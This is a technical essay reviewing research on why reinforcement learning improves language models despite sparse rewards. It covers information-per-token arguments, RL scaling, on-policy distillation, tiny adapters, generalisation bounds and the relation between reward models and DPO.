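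For RL on long reasoning, Ord assumes an answer is at least 10,000 tokens long. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. A single pass/fail verdict at the end therefore gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, such as research engineering work that takes a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens, so the verdict gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. Pretraining would then provide 30,000 times as much information per token as reasoning RL and 3 million times as much as agent RL.

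Ord checks the pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4. He estimates that its weights have room for about 3 bits per training token, so the model could in principle have stored all the information it was offered. The result depends heavily on the model. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B has room for only 0.075 bits per training token, since it has 70 billion 16-bit weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It therefore can't have kept anything close to 3 bits from each token. The gap is smaller with this figure, but 0.075 bits is still 750 times the ceiling for reasoning RL.

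Ord notes that the count is only an upper limit on what a model could learn, so a method with a higher limit won't necessarily teach it more. A trainer could also raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. A 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Some bits are also worth more than others, since users nearly always care whether an answer solved the task but rarely care about the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Patel similarly thinks that RL's few bits may be an advantage, because training then changes only what it needs to.

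These caveats matter because RL had plainly been working. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge, who initially agreed with Ord's style of reasoning, describes being puzzled by RL's success for a long time before finding an explanation.

Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits the range of tasks a model learns from RL rather than how good it can get at each one. RL can make a system superhuman at a narrow task, as DeepMind's game-playing programs showed, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so each new GPT model turned out to have abilities its developers had not expected. Ord predicts that as RL takes up more of training, models will keep improving on the tasks developers train for but show fewer unexpected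 abilities elsewhere.

### Whether this explains how RL scales

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) examines the charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. They show how scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, changed as OpenAI increased either RL compute or inference compute (the compute the model used to answer each question). Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%. A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, is consistent with this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

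Ord then estimated the compute needed to match one of the early jumps between GPT models, each of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Earlier work suggested that such a jump is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL seems to need twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching the jump would take a million times more RL compute. Ord thought that developers had made progress with little extra compute only because they started with so little RL, and that one or two more jumps in reasoning ability would exhaust these easy gains.

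Ord presented this poor scaling as fitting the poor supply of information, but a reader pointed out a problem with the connection. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of compute, as $a + b\log C$. If RL is $k$ times less efficient, performance becomes

$$a + b\log(C/k) = a + b\log C - b\log k.$$

The line moves down but its slope, $b$, stays the same, so even a 10,000-fold handicap would not make each further tenfold increase less useful. The handicap would have to grow during training to do that.

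Ord agreed that the theory did not quite fit the data, and suggested a mechanism that might help explain it. DeepSeek-R1's answers grew steadily during RL, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of steps, its slope would then be half as steep when plotted against the logarithm of compute. This would account for RL needing twice as many factors of ten of compute as pretraining, but Ord's estimate for matching a GPT jump implied three times as many. If longer answers are the cause, limiting their growth should make RL scale better, which makes the problem look less fundamental.

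*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that a few points on a company's launch charts are too little data to support the 10,000-fold figure. It also cites an experiment in which an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs, so the early slope may reflect methods that nobody had yet tried hard to improve.

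Epoch AI accepts Ord's point that much of RL's benefit comes from helping models use longer answers well, and that users pay for those answers every time. But it expects the cost to fall quickly. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach that score in December. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year.

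Neither side of this exchange directly tests the theory that RL gets too little information. The charts compare more RL with more inference, and a shallow slope could come from too few good training problems as easily as from too little information. A better test would keep the model's practice the same and vary how much feedback it gets.

### A teacher that marks every token

On-policy distillation comes close to such a test. A student model writes its own answers, as in RL, and a teacher model then scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point. The student's advantage for a token $y_t$ is

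$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is $-2.3$, and the token becomes less likely. An RL model that makes an arithmetic error halfway through an answer learns only that the answer was wrong, while the distilled student gets a low score near the place where it went astray.

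Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) cites a comparison by the Qwen3 developers. RL brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME problems in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. But the distilled model learned from a stronger model, a source of mathematical skill that the RL model lacked.

To make the comparison fairer, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Distillation reached the teacher's performance in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL. It used 50 to 100 times less compute, because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. In a further run, the student trained on a single problem, with 5,120 rollouts in total, and roughly matched the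 teacher.

This is good evidence that feedback on every token can greatly speed up learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of bits, because the teacher had already been trained with RL. The teacher could lead the student straight to a way of reasoning that the first model had found by trial and error. Thinking Machines Lab also interprets the result this way, describing RL as a search for strategies and distillation as a shortcut to the final one. If nobody has trained the teacher yet, the comparison should include its RL run. The abstract of *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends sparse rewards for models that can discover better behaviour, and a teacher's dense scores for compressing that behaviour into another model.

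The effect of distillation depends heavily on what the teacher has learned. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) kept the scoring method the same and changed the teacher. A stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same training pipeline as the 1.5-billion-parameter student brought only limited improvement. The same kind of teacher produced much larger gains after it had been trained further with RL. The team then distilled a small model that had improved through RL towards its own earlier version, and it lost almost exactly what RL had taught it. A larger teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, reduced the student's performance to the same level. The student got a score for every token in all these runs, so the number of scores can't explain why some runs helped and others did harm.

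A defender of the bit count could fairly reply that a teacher with nothing new to teach provides little information, however many scores it gives, so counting tokens doesn't measure information either. Many of the scores turn out to be redundant. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) trained a student on 64 fixed answers to one problem and varied how much of each answer the teacher scored, from the first 128 tokens up to 7,168. Scores beyond the first 1,024 tokens added little accuracy. Later tokens were still useful for training, but the student learned largely the same thing from different parts of an answer. Training on any one block of 1,024 tokens closed about 92% of the gap between student and teacher within that block, and 46% to 70% of the gap in blocks that the teacher never scored.

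Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-OPD*, discarded token scores at random. With a student and teacher of 4 billion parameters each, scoring 10% of the tokens gave 70.6% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, scoring 30% gave 72.6%, and scoring all of them gave 71.2%. Dropping a fifth of the scores improved a much smaller student's result from 30.2% to 38.4%, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to learn from so many noisy scores. Choosing the tokens carefully can work even better. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) derived its scores by comparing a small model before and after RL. Keeping only the scores at the 10% of positions where the two versions differed most beat full scoring in seven of eight settings and matched it in the other.

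These results are evidence that learning isn't simply proportional to the number of bits received. They don't show that a single verdict per answer is enough, because scoring a tenth of a 2,000-token answer still provides 200 scores. Comparing two runs with the same teacher, one giving the student a score for each token and the other giving only the total for the whole answer, would settle the matter, since the teacher's knowledge would be the same in both.

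### Breadth in newer models

If Ord is right about breadth, models trained with more RL should improve mainly on what developers train them for. There is some evidence against this. The RL model that Huan and colleagues trained only on mathematics also improved on non-reasoning tasks. Among commercial models, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also says that long reasoning trained with RLVR has probably sped up general progress. Tillman adds that some models now keep improving when they spend far more compute on a task than they ever did in training, so at least their ability to use more time productively generalises beyond their training conditions.

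Faster progress on benchmarks is an imperfect test of Ord's prediction, which was about abilities that nobody trained. Developers have also been applying RL to more subjects, so a model can become broader through that extra training or through transfer. An average over well-known benchmarks can't separate the two effects.

Patel sees signs of weak transfer in computer use, such as ordering goods from a website. In June 2026 he wrote that progress there had been much slower than in coding, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. He argues that RL needs a great many attempts because the model learns so little from each, and that trainers can run a thousand identical copies of a coding task but can't send a thousand agents through a real shop's checkout. He expected simulated copies of common websites to solve the problem for computer use. He considers it an open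 question whether RL on other tasks will be enough for winning elections or building a company, where nobody can replay the attempt and the result may take years.

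## The view that a little well-aimed information is enough

A count of bits per token measures how much information RL supplies, but not how much of it is relevant to the task. In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge used this difference to explain why RL works at all. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes ten steps are enough for a large gain. Ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing, although every token provides feedback. If the number of bits alone determined how fast a model improves, ten steps of pretraining should achieve more than ten steps of RL.

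A small number of RL steps can involve a lot of data, since one step can use hundreds of long rollouts. Even so, the pass/fail rewards provide very little information. With 64 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, ten steps provide at most 5,120 bits, or 640 bytes.

### Signal and noise

Millidge thinks the difference in objectives explains this. Pretraining and SFT score the model on how well it predicts every token, though most tokens don't affect whether an answer is right. RL scores only success, so it provides far fewer bits, but all of them concern the task. As support, Millidge says that repeated SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than a policy gradient, even though both train on much the same text.

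With enough rollouts, a single verdict per answer can be sufficient to identify the useful part of a long answer. Suppose half of a model's solutions include a check of the units, and these pass 60% of the time, while the others pass 40% of the time. Half of the solutions also use "thus" where the rest use "so", which has no effect on the result. With a baseline of 0.5, each rollout gets an advantage of +0.5 if it passes and −0.5 if it fails. One passing rollout that contains both the check and "thus" makes both more likely by the same amount. Over many rollouts, though, solutions with the check get an average advantage of +0.1, while those with "thus" average zero. After $N$ rollouts, the random error in such an average is about $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. This error is as large as the check's 0.1 advantage at 25 rollouts, and a tenth as large at 2,500.

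SFT does not separate the habits that matter from those that don't. If the demonstrators check units and write "thus", the model learns both habits, and more demonstrations strengthen both. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, saying that fresh samples with rewards let the relevant differences add up while the irrelevant ones cancel.

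The cancelling takes many rollouts, so Millidge's description of the reward bit as "all signal" is too strong. The bit concerns the task, but the trainer applies it to every token in the rollout. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) show the harm this can do in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions and collected false statements from the reasoning in rollouts that ended with the right answer. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and tested the models on it before and after the update that rewarded it. The models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often afterwards, compared with 0.17 points for false statements they had made about questions outside the training set.

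Retracting a statement later in the same rollout gave no protection. The effect was also strongest for questions with few correct rollouts, as expected, because there were fewer successes to average over and GRPO gave each one a larger advantage. Choosing a false option in a quiz is less serious than asserting it unprompted, but the models also became more likely to write the statements. RL on factual questions can therefore teach a model errors that it corrected in its own rollouts, although corrected errors may do little damage in mathematics.

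### Why the starting model matters

Millidge also applies this account to pretraining, where progress slows when the useful part of each update becomes small relative to the noise. Developers can reduce the noise by lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight change). The loss then drops quickly before levelling off again. Millidge sees the fast early gains of RL as a similar drop, but concentrated on one kind of task, whereas the improvement in pretraining is spread thinly over everything the model predicts.

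RL still provides few bits of information, so they are enough only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour. Millidge therefore accepts Patel's point that pretraining must first bring the pass rate up to a reasonable level. He explains the growth of mid-training in the same way. In this stage, developers continue pretraining on text that resembles the target tasks, which makes successes common enough for RL to begin and leaves RL less to change. Older game-playing systems had no such start and had to learn everything, including perception, from the score, so they needed enormous amounts of play.

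The account would also explain why Atari-playing systems could reuse old games freely, while RL on language models can break down if the rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, or even if the sampling software rounds numbers differently from the training software. Reusing old data makes updates less noisy but biases them. Millidge argues that noise is the bigger problem for a system that has learned almost nothing, while even a small bias can push a pretrained model's finely tuned weights in a harmful direction.

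If this is right, RL should produce quick gains on the tasks it rewards and little change, or slight losses, elsewhere. Millidge thinks that neither RL nor pretraining generalises far, and that pretraining only appears to because predicting web text involves so many different tasks. The prediction about RL fits poorly with the experiment by Huan and colleagues, in which RL on mathematics alone also improved performance on non-reasoning tasks. A defender could say that those tasks share something with mathematics, such as following instructions, but the prediction is hard to test without a way to tell in advance which tasks share enough. Millidge calls the account speculative and reports no experiments of his own.

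### How small an update can be

If RL needs to convey only a few bits, a small change to the weights should be able to hold them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman, tested this with LoRA adapters of different ranks. The main RL experiments used Llama-3.1-8B rather than a Qwen model, because the Qwen models' pretraining data had improved their mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what RL added. Schulman trained the model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH, and tried a range of learning rates for each setting. LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight, within the noise of RL.

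With SFT, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind, and they fell behind sooner at lower ranks. They seemed to be running out of capacity.

This contrast is unsurprising given the amount of information involved. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million trainable parameters. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter would have room for about 6 million bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger project, used about 5.3 million rollouts, and Schulman predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its result too.

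Enough capacity doesn't guarantee success, though. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems and got 79.3% with a rank-1 adapter and 77.3% with full fine-tuning, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ranks 128 and 256 scored below 5%. A larger adapter has more capacity, so the training itself must have failed. Schulman saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same model and different training settings. On logic puzzles, with a single run per method, a rank-8 adapter reached only 11.8%, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning. The adapter had 22 million parameters, and one pass over 10,000 puzzles with 8 rollouts each produces only 80,000 verdicts, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap.

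The same study supports Millidge's view that the starting model must be capable. Llama 3.1 8B and a third model, Apertus 8B, stayed below 4% on the hard problems with every adapter, although Llama had learned well from the easier problems in Schulman's experiments. Kazakov and Javat suspect that the amount of pretraining matters, since Qwen3 was pretrained on more than twice as much text, but the three models also differ in design and data, so comparing them can't settle the question.

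### Thirteen parameters

Rank-1 LoRA still has millions of parameters, and Morris and colleagues wanted to know how far below that RL could go. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ and capture its strongest directions. The matrices $P_i$ are random. Training keeps all of these matrices fixed and adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, each of which changes many weights at once in a fixed random pattern. Many layers can share the same numbers, which keeps the total small.

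GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters, stored in 26 bytes, and to 95% by training 120. With the same parameter counts, SFT on the dataset's answers reached only 83% and 84%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

It is less clear how much of this performance came from RL. The untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in the paper's text but 88.2% in its results table. If the baseline is 76%, RL with 13 parameters gained 15 points and SFT gained 7. If it is 88.2%, RL gained about 3 points and SFT made the model worse. Harder tests are better evidence, so the table below gives percentage scores for the same model after RL on difficult mathematics problems. The average covers six benchmarks.

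| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training just 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieved 87%. Those 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, far too little to hold a mathematics course, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that RL mainly changed the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, as one would expect if they had less left to learn.

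The comparison with SFT is weaker evidence for the signal-to-noise argument, because the two methods differed in more than the reward. SFT used answers from the dataset, while RL used the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. They also tested only mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make a small update unusually effective.

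### Whether a narrow channel forces generalisation

One can also argue from these results that a model that can take in only a little information about its training problems cannot memorise them, so what it learns should also work on new problems. The "information bottleneck" here is the channel from the reward to the weights, not a compressed reward model.

There is a theorem behind the idea. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, consider a training set $S$ of $n$ examples and the weights $W$ that a learner produces from it. For a loss between 0 and 1, their result becomes

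$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss on new examples} - \text{loss on training examples}\big]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}},$$

where $I(S;W)$ is the mutual information between the training set and the weights, in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). In RLVR the loss on a problem can be the model's chance of getting it wrong, so the left side is the expected difference in accuracy between training problems and new ones. If the weights ignore the training set, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes, the mutual information and the gap are both zero. A model can therefore have no gap because it has learned nothing. The theorem limits overfitting and makes no promise about accuracy.

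The papers on the two adapter experiments report enough detail to apply the bound, although neither applies it. For the MATH run, 320,000 bits are about 221,800 nats. Dividing by twice 10,000 gives 11.1, whose square root is 3.3. In the TinyLoRA run, the rewards supplied up to about 90,000 bits, because GRPO went over GSM8K's 7,473 training problems (which the paper rounds to 7,500) three times with 4 rollouts per problem. The 13 trained numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold only 208 bits.

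| What limits the information | Bits in total | Bits per problem | Largest expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the MATH run | 320,000 | 32 | 3.3 |
| Rewards in the TinyLoRA run | 89,676 | 12 | 2.0 |
| The 13 TinyLoRA parameters | 208 | 0.028 | 0.10 |

Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so the bounds in the first two rows rule out nothing. But under the third, a model that scored 95% on its training problems would have an expected accuracy of at least 85% on new ones. The paper gives two figures for the untrained model, one below 85% and one above, so it isn't clear that the bound guarantees any improvement.

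The bound depends only on the number of bits per problem, $k$, and equals $0.59\sqrt{k}$. A single pass/fail verdict per problem therefore allows a gap of up to 59 points, and three verdicts allow any gap at all. Lowering the bound to 10 points would require limiting feedback to about one bit for every 35 problems. One bit per rollout is much less than the roughly 16 bits it takes to specify a token, but it is still far too much for the bound to guarantee a small gap.

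The useful bound comes entirely from the size of the adapter. It would be the same for SFT with 13 parameters, which scored 8 points lower on GSM8K, so it can't explain why RL did better.

The calculation also assumes that the training problems are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and that the pretrained model has not seen them, which is doubtful for Qwen. The random matrices and other design choices must not depend on the training problems either, but this matters less, because picking the best of 1,000 designs would add only 10 bits and leave the bound at about 0.10. The theorem concerns the average over many possible training sets, so an unlucky run could have a larger gap.

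The reward rows depend on a stronger assumption, that the weights gain information about the training set only through the rewards. Thinking Machines Lab give a proof that one policy-gradient update can't convey more information about the reward function than the entropy of the advantage. But the update also depends on text that the model wrote in response to a question, so it can convey information about the question too. This does seem to happen. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models prompted with only the markers that open a user's turn reproduced some of their training data, including questions used for RL.

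However, the weights may keep much less information than the rewards supply, so the true limit on the gap may be smaller than these rows suggest. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) derives a tighter bound from the information the weights hold about each training example. This bound is also easier to estimate from experiments.

Zhu and colleagues obtained much stronger guarantees with a related theorem that uses the compressed size of the update. They trained a teacher with RL, distilled it into a TinyLoRA student with 3,984 parameters, and rounded each parameter to one of five values. The compressed updates were 3,426 to 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte, for training sets of 440,000 to 2.5 million problems. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and within 6 to 11 points of the student's actual score.

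This is good evidence that a useful RL-trained skill can fit into very few bits, but it counts against the idea that the skill generalises because the reward carries little information. The theorem depends only on the final update and its accuracy, not on how much information went into finding that update, and the student learned from a teacher's score on every token. Training the same tiny adapter directly with RL, which provides less feedback, gave rewards about 10% lower and weaker guarantees.

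We can also learn less about memorisation from the guarantees than the sizes of the training sets suggest. The teacher and the student each trained for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so together they saw at most 25,600 problems, under 6% of even the smallest set. The theorem compares accuracy on the whole set with accuracy on new problems, but most of the set was also new to the model.

### Memorising one bit at a time

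A verdict of at most one bit can't specify a whole answer, but several verdicts together can. The answer to a problem from the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits to specify, and 32 rollouts can supply up to 32 bits. In practice the model may need only one success, because the passing rollout contains the answer and the update makes it more likely. The bit count therefore doesn't rule out that the model in the MATH run memorised the final answer to every problem it had solved.

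The most extreme test suggests that RL doesn't usually start by overfitting. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes training a model on a single mathematics problem, with 1,024 rollouts at each step. Accuracy on that problem levelled off before step 100, but accuracy on the test problems kept rising. Signs of overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps on one problem and 1,800 on another, or well over a million rollouts in each case. By then, the model's answers to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of unintelligible multilingual text, though its answers to the test problems remained normal and accurate.

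With one training problem, the bound stops being informative once the weights hold more than about 3 bits about that problem. The model generalised anyway, for reasons the theorem doesn't capture. Millidge suggests that the practice strengthened a way of working that the model already had and could apply to other problems. Memorising the answer would have earned the same reward, so the reward alone can't have made the model learn the more general solution.

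All of these bounds apply only to new problems of the same kind. They don't cover a change to the card values in the game that Chu and colleagues used, or a model trained on mathematics answering questions about medicine. When Zhu and colleagues tested their students on other subjects, the results varied widely, although every update was less than a kilobyte. The student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general-knowledge questions 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, while the student trained to write database queries had a guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the base model's.

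## The view that the training data makes the difference

The data a model is trained on can matter a great deal, as the uneven results of Zhu and colleagues' student models suggest. Some researchers think differences in training data explain most of the gap between RL and SFT.

### Two routes to the same policy

A trainer can skip RLHF's reward model and train the policy directly on the human comparisons, making the answers people chose more likely than the ones they rejected. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that both methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions.

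The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express the same things. Any policy $\pi$ defines a score for answers, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and the reward model must be able to represent exactly the scores that some policy defines. Using the Bradley-Terry formula, the direct route looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big),$$

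where the sum runs over the comparisons, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. This is maximum likelihood, because it picks the policy under which people's actual choices are most probable. Reward modelling maximises the same sum with $r(x,y)$ in place of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Both searches maximise the same quantity over the same set of functions, so they find the same one, and $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.

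RL then has to find the best policy for $\hat r$. The simplest version of the theorem replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, so the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore $\hat\pi$, the same policy that the direct route gave.

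For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. Training the policy directly on these choices gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A reward model fitted to the same choices scores A higher than B by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy then makes A four times as likely as B, so the probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.2.

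The argument also holds with the usual KL penalty if the score is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model and the model can represent the best policy. The direct route is then direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The theorem holds for any number of comparisons but assumes that each search finds the exact optimum.

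When RL uses a reward model, the scores for new answers come from a model fitted to the original human comparisons. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Sampling from the policy therefore adds no information about human preferences, and the reward model may lose some of what the comparisons contained. The argument applies less directly to RLVR, where a program checks each new rollout instead of estimating its quality from old labels.

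### Why the reward model still helps

In practice, training with a reward model usually works better than training directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues confirmed this on a task of summarising forum posts, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used DPO for both methods so that the optimiser would not affect the result. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both methods started from the same SFT model and took the same number of steps, and the reward model was trained on the same human comparisons, but GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries more often. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

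The team tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, which suggests that extra samples didn't just make the optimum easier to find. Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single policy, so the improvement didn't seem to depend on training the reward model on a wide range of answers. Both methods used the same penalty for drifting from the reference model, so poorer control over drift didn't seem to fully explain the difference either.

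Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that a checker is often simpler to learn than a producer, which they call the generation-verification gap. In a maze, a checker needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a producer must learn which way to turn at every junction. The same may be true of summaries, since it is easier to notice that a summary leaves out the main point than to write one that includes it. As evidence, they report that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

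This explanation has to be reconciled with the theorem, which already assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same functions. Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. Training a reward model therefore tends to produce a simple reward, and RL then searches for the optimal policy under that reward. In effect, the search covers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The team proved that RLHF gives the maximum-likelihood answer within this smaller set if the policy can represent the optimum exactly. Training a reward model therefore makes better use of a limited number of labels, even though it adds no information.

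If this is right, RL's advantage should shrink when checking is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, producing a good summary should be about as easy as recognising one. A round of online training after offline DPO raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- **A reward based on one reference text.** The team replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a summary a person wrote. A checker would have to know that text, and could then simply copy it out. Online training brought no improvement, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

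Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. Two-word answers leave little room for early mistakes to cause later ones, so practice on the model's own writing should matter less. A reward model that cannot see the reference text may also score summaries badly, and then training on its scores shouldn't help under any theory. The advantage should disappear with enough labels, but on ordinary summaries it stayed at 10 to 12 points as the team varied the amount of preference data. The team suggests that learning the producer directly would take far more data.

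Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give theoretical support for the idea that a simple reward takes fewer labels to learn. In their constructed task, an answer has $d$ features but the true reward depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward learner restricted to $k$ features has an error of order $(k\log d)/n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, these errors scale as $1000/n$ and about $69/n$, so the reward learner would need roughly a fourteenth as many comparisons, ignoring constants. But DPO can do better if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. This is a practical concern because reward models can be much smaller than the policies they train. InstructGPT used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion.

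Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of the explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. A policy trained with DPO can also score answers, by how much more likely it makes them than the reference model does, but it usually ranks them less accurately than a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to produce correct ones, which counts against the idea that it ranks them less accurately because it has to learn both. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, and training doubles the probability of every correct answer while leaving the wrong ones almost unchanged. The model now scores every correct answer above every wrong one, but it will still almost never write a correct one.

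Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. A small model trained in this way told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than a separate reward model's 98.0%, but it never produced a valid route. They attribute the usual difference in ranking accuracy to DPO's greater dependence on exact wording. Their result illustrates the claim that producing is harder than checking, but it also means that a separate reward model's better rankings are not good evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation.

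### A filter inside the algorithm

With RLVR there is often no reward model to learn, so this explanation matters less. A different version of the data view starts from GRPO's habit of ignoring any prompt whose rollouts all get the same reward. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes eight independent rollouts, the chance that they include both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

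This is 99% at $p = 0.5$ but only about 8% at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. GRPO therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty, even without an explicit step to select them. SFT trains on every example.

The methods also differ in how they weight easy and hard prompts, though all are designed to make correct answers more likely. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that with pass/fail rewards, several algorithms maximise the average over prompts of an increasing function of $p$, the probability of a correct answer. For a plain policy gradient the function is $p$ itself. For GRPO with many rollouts it is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and for rejection sampling it is close to $\log p$. SFT also maximises $\log p$ when a prompt has only one correct answer.

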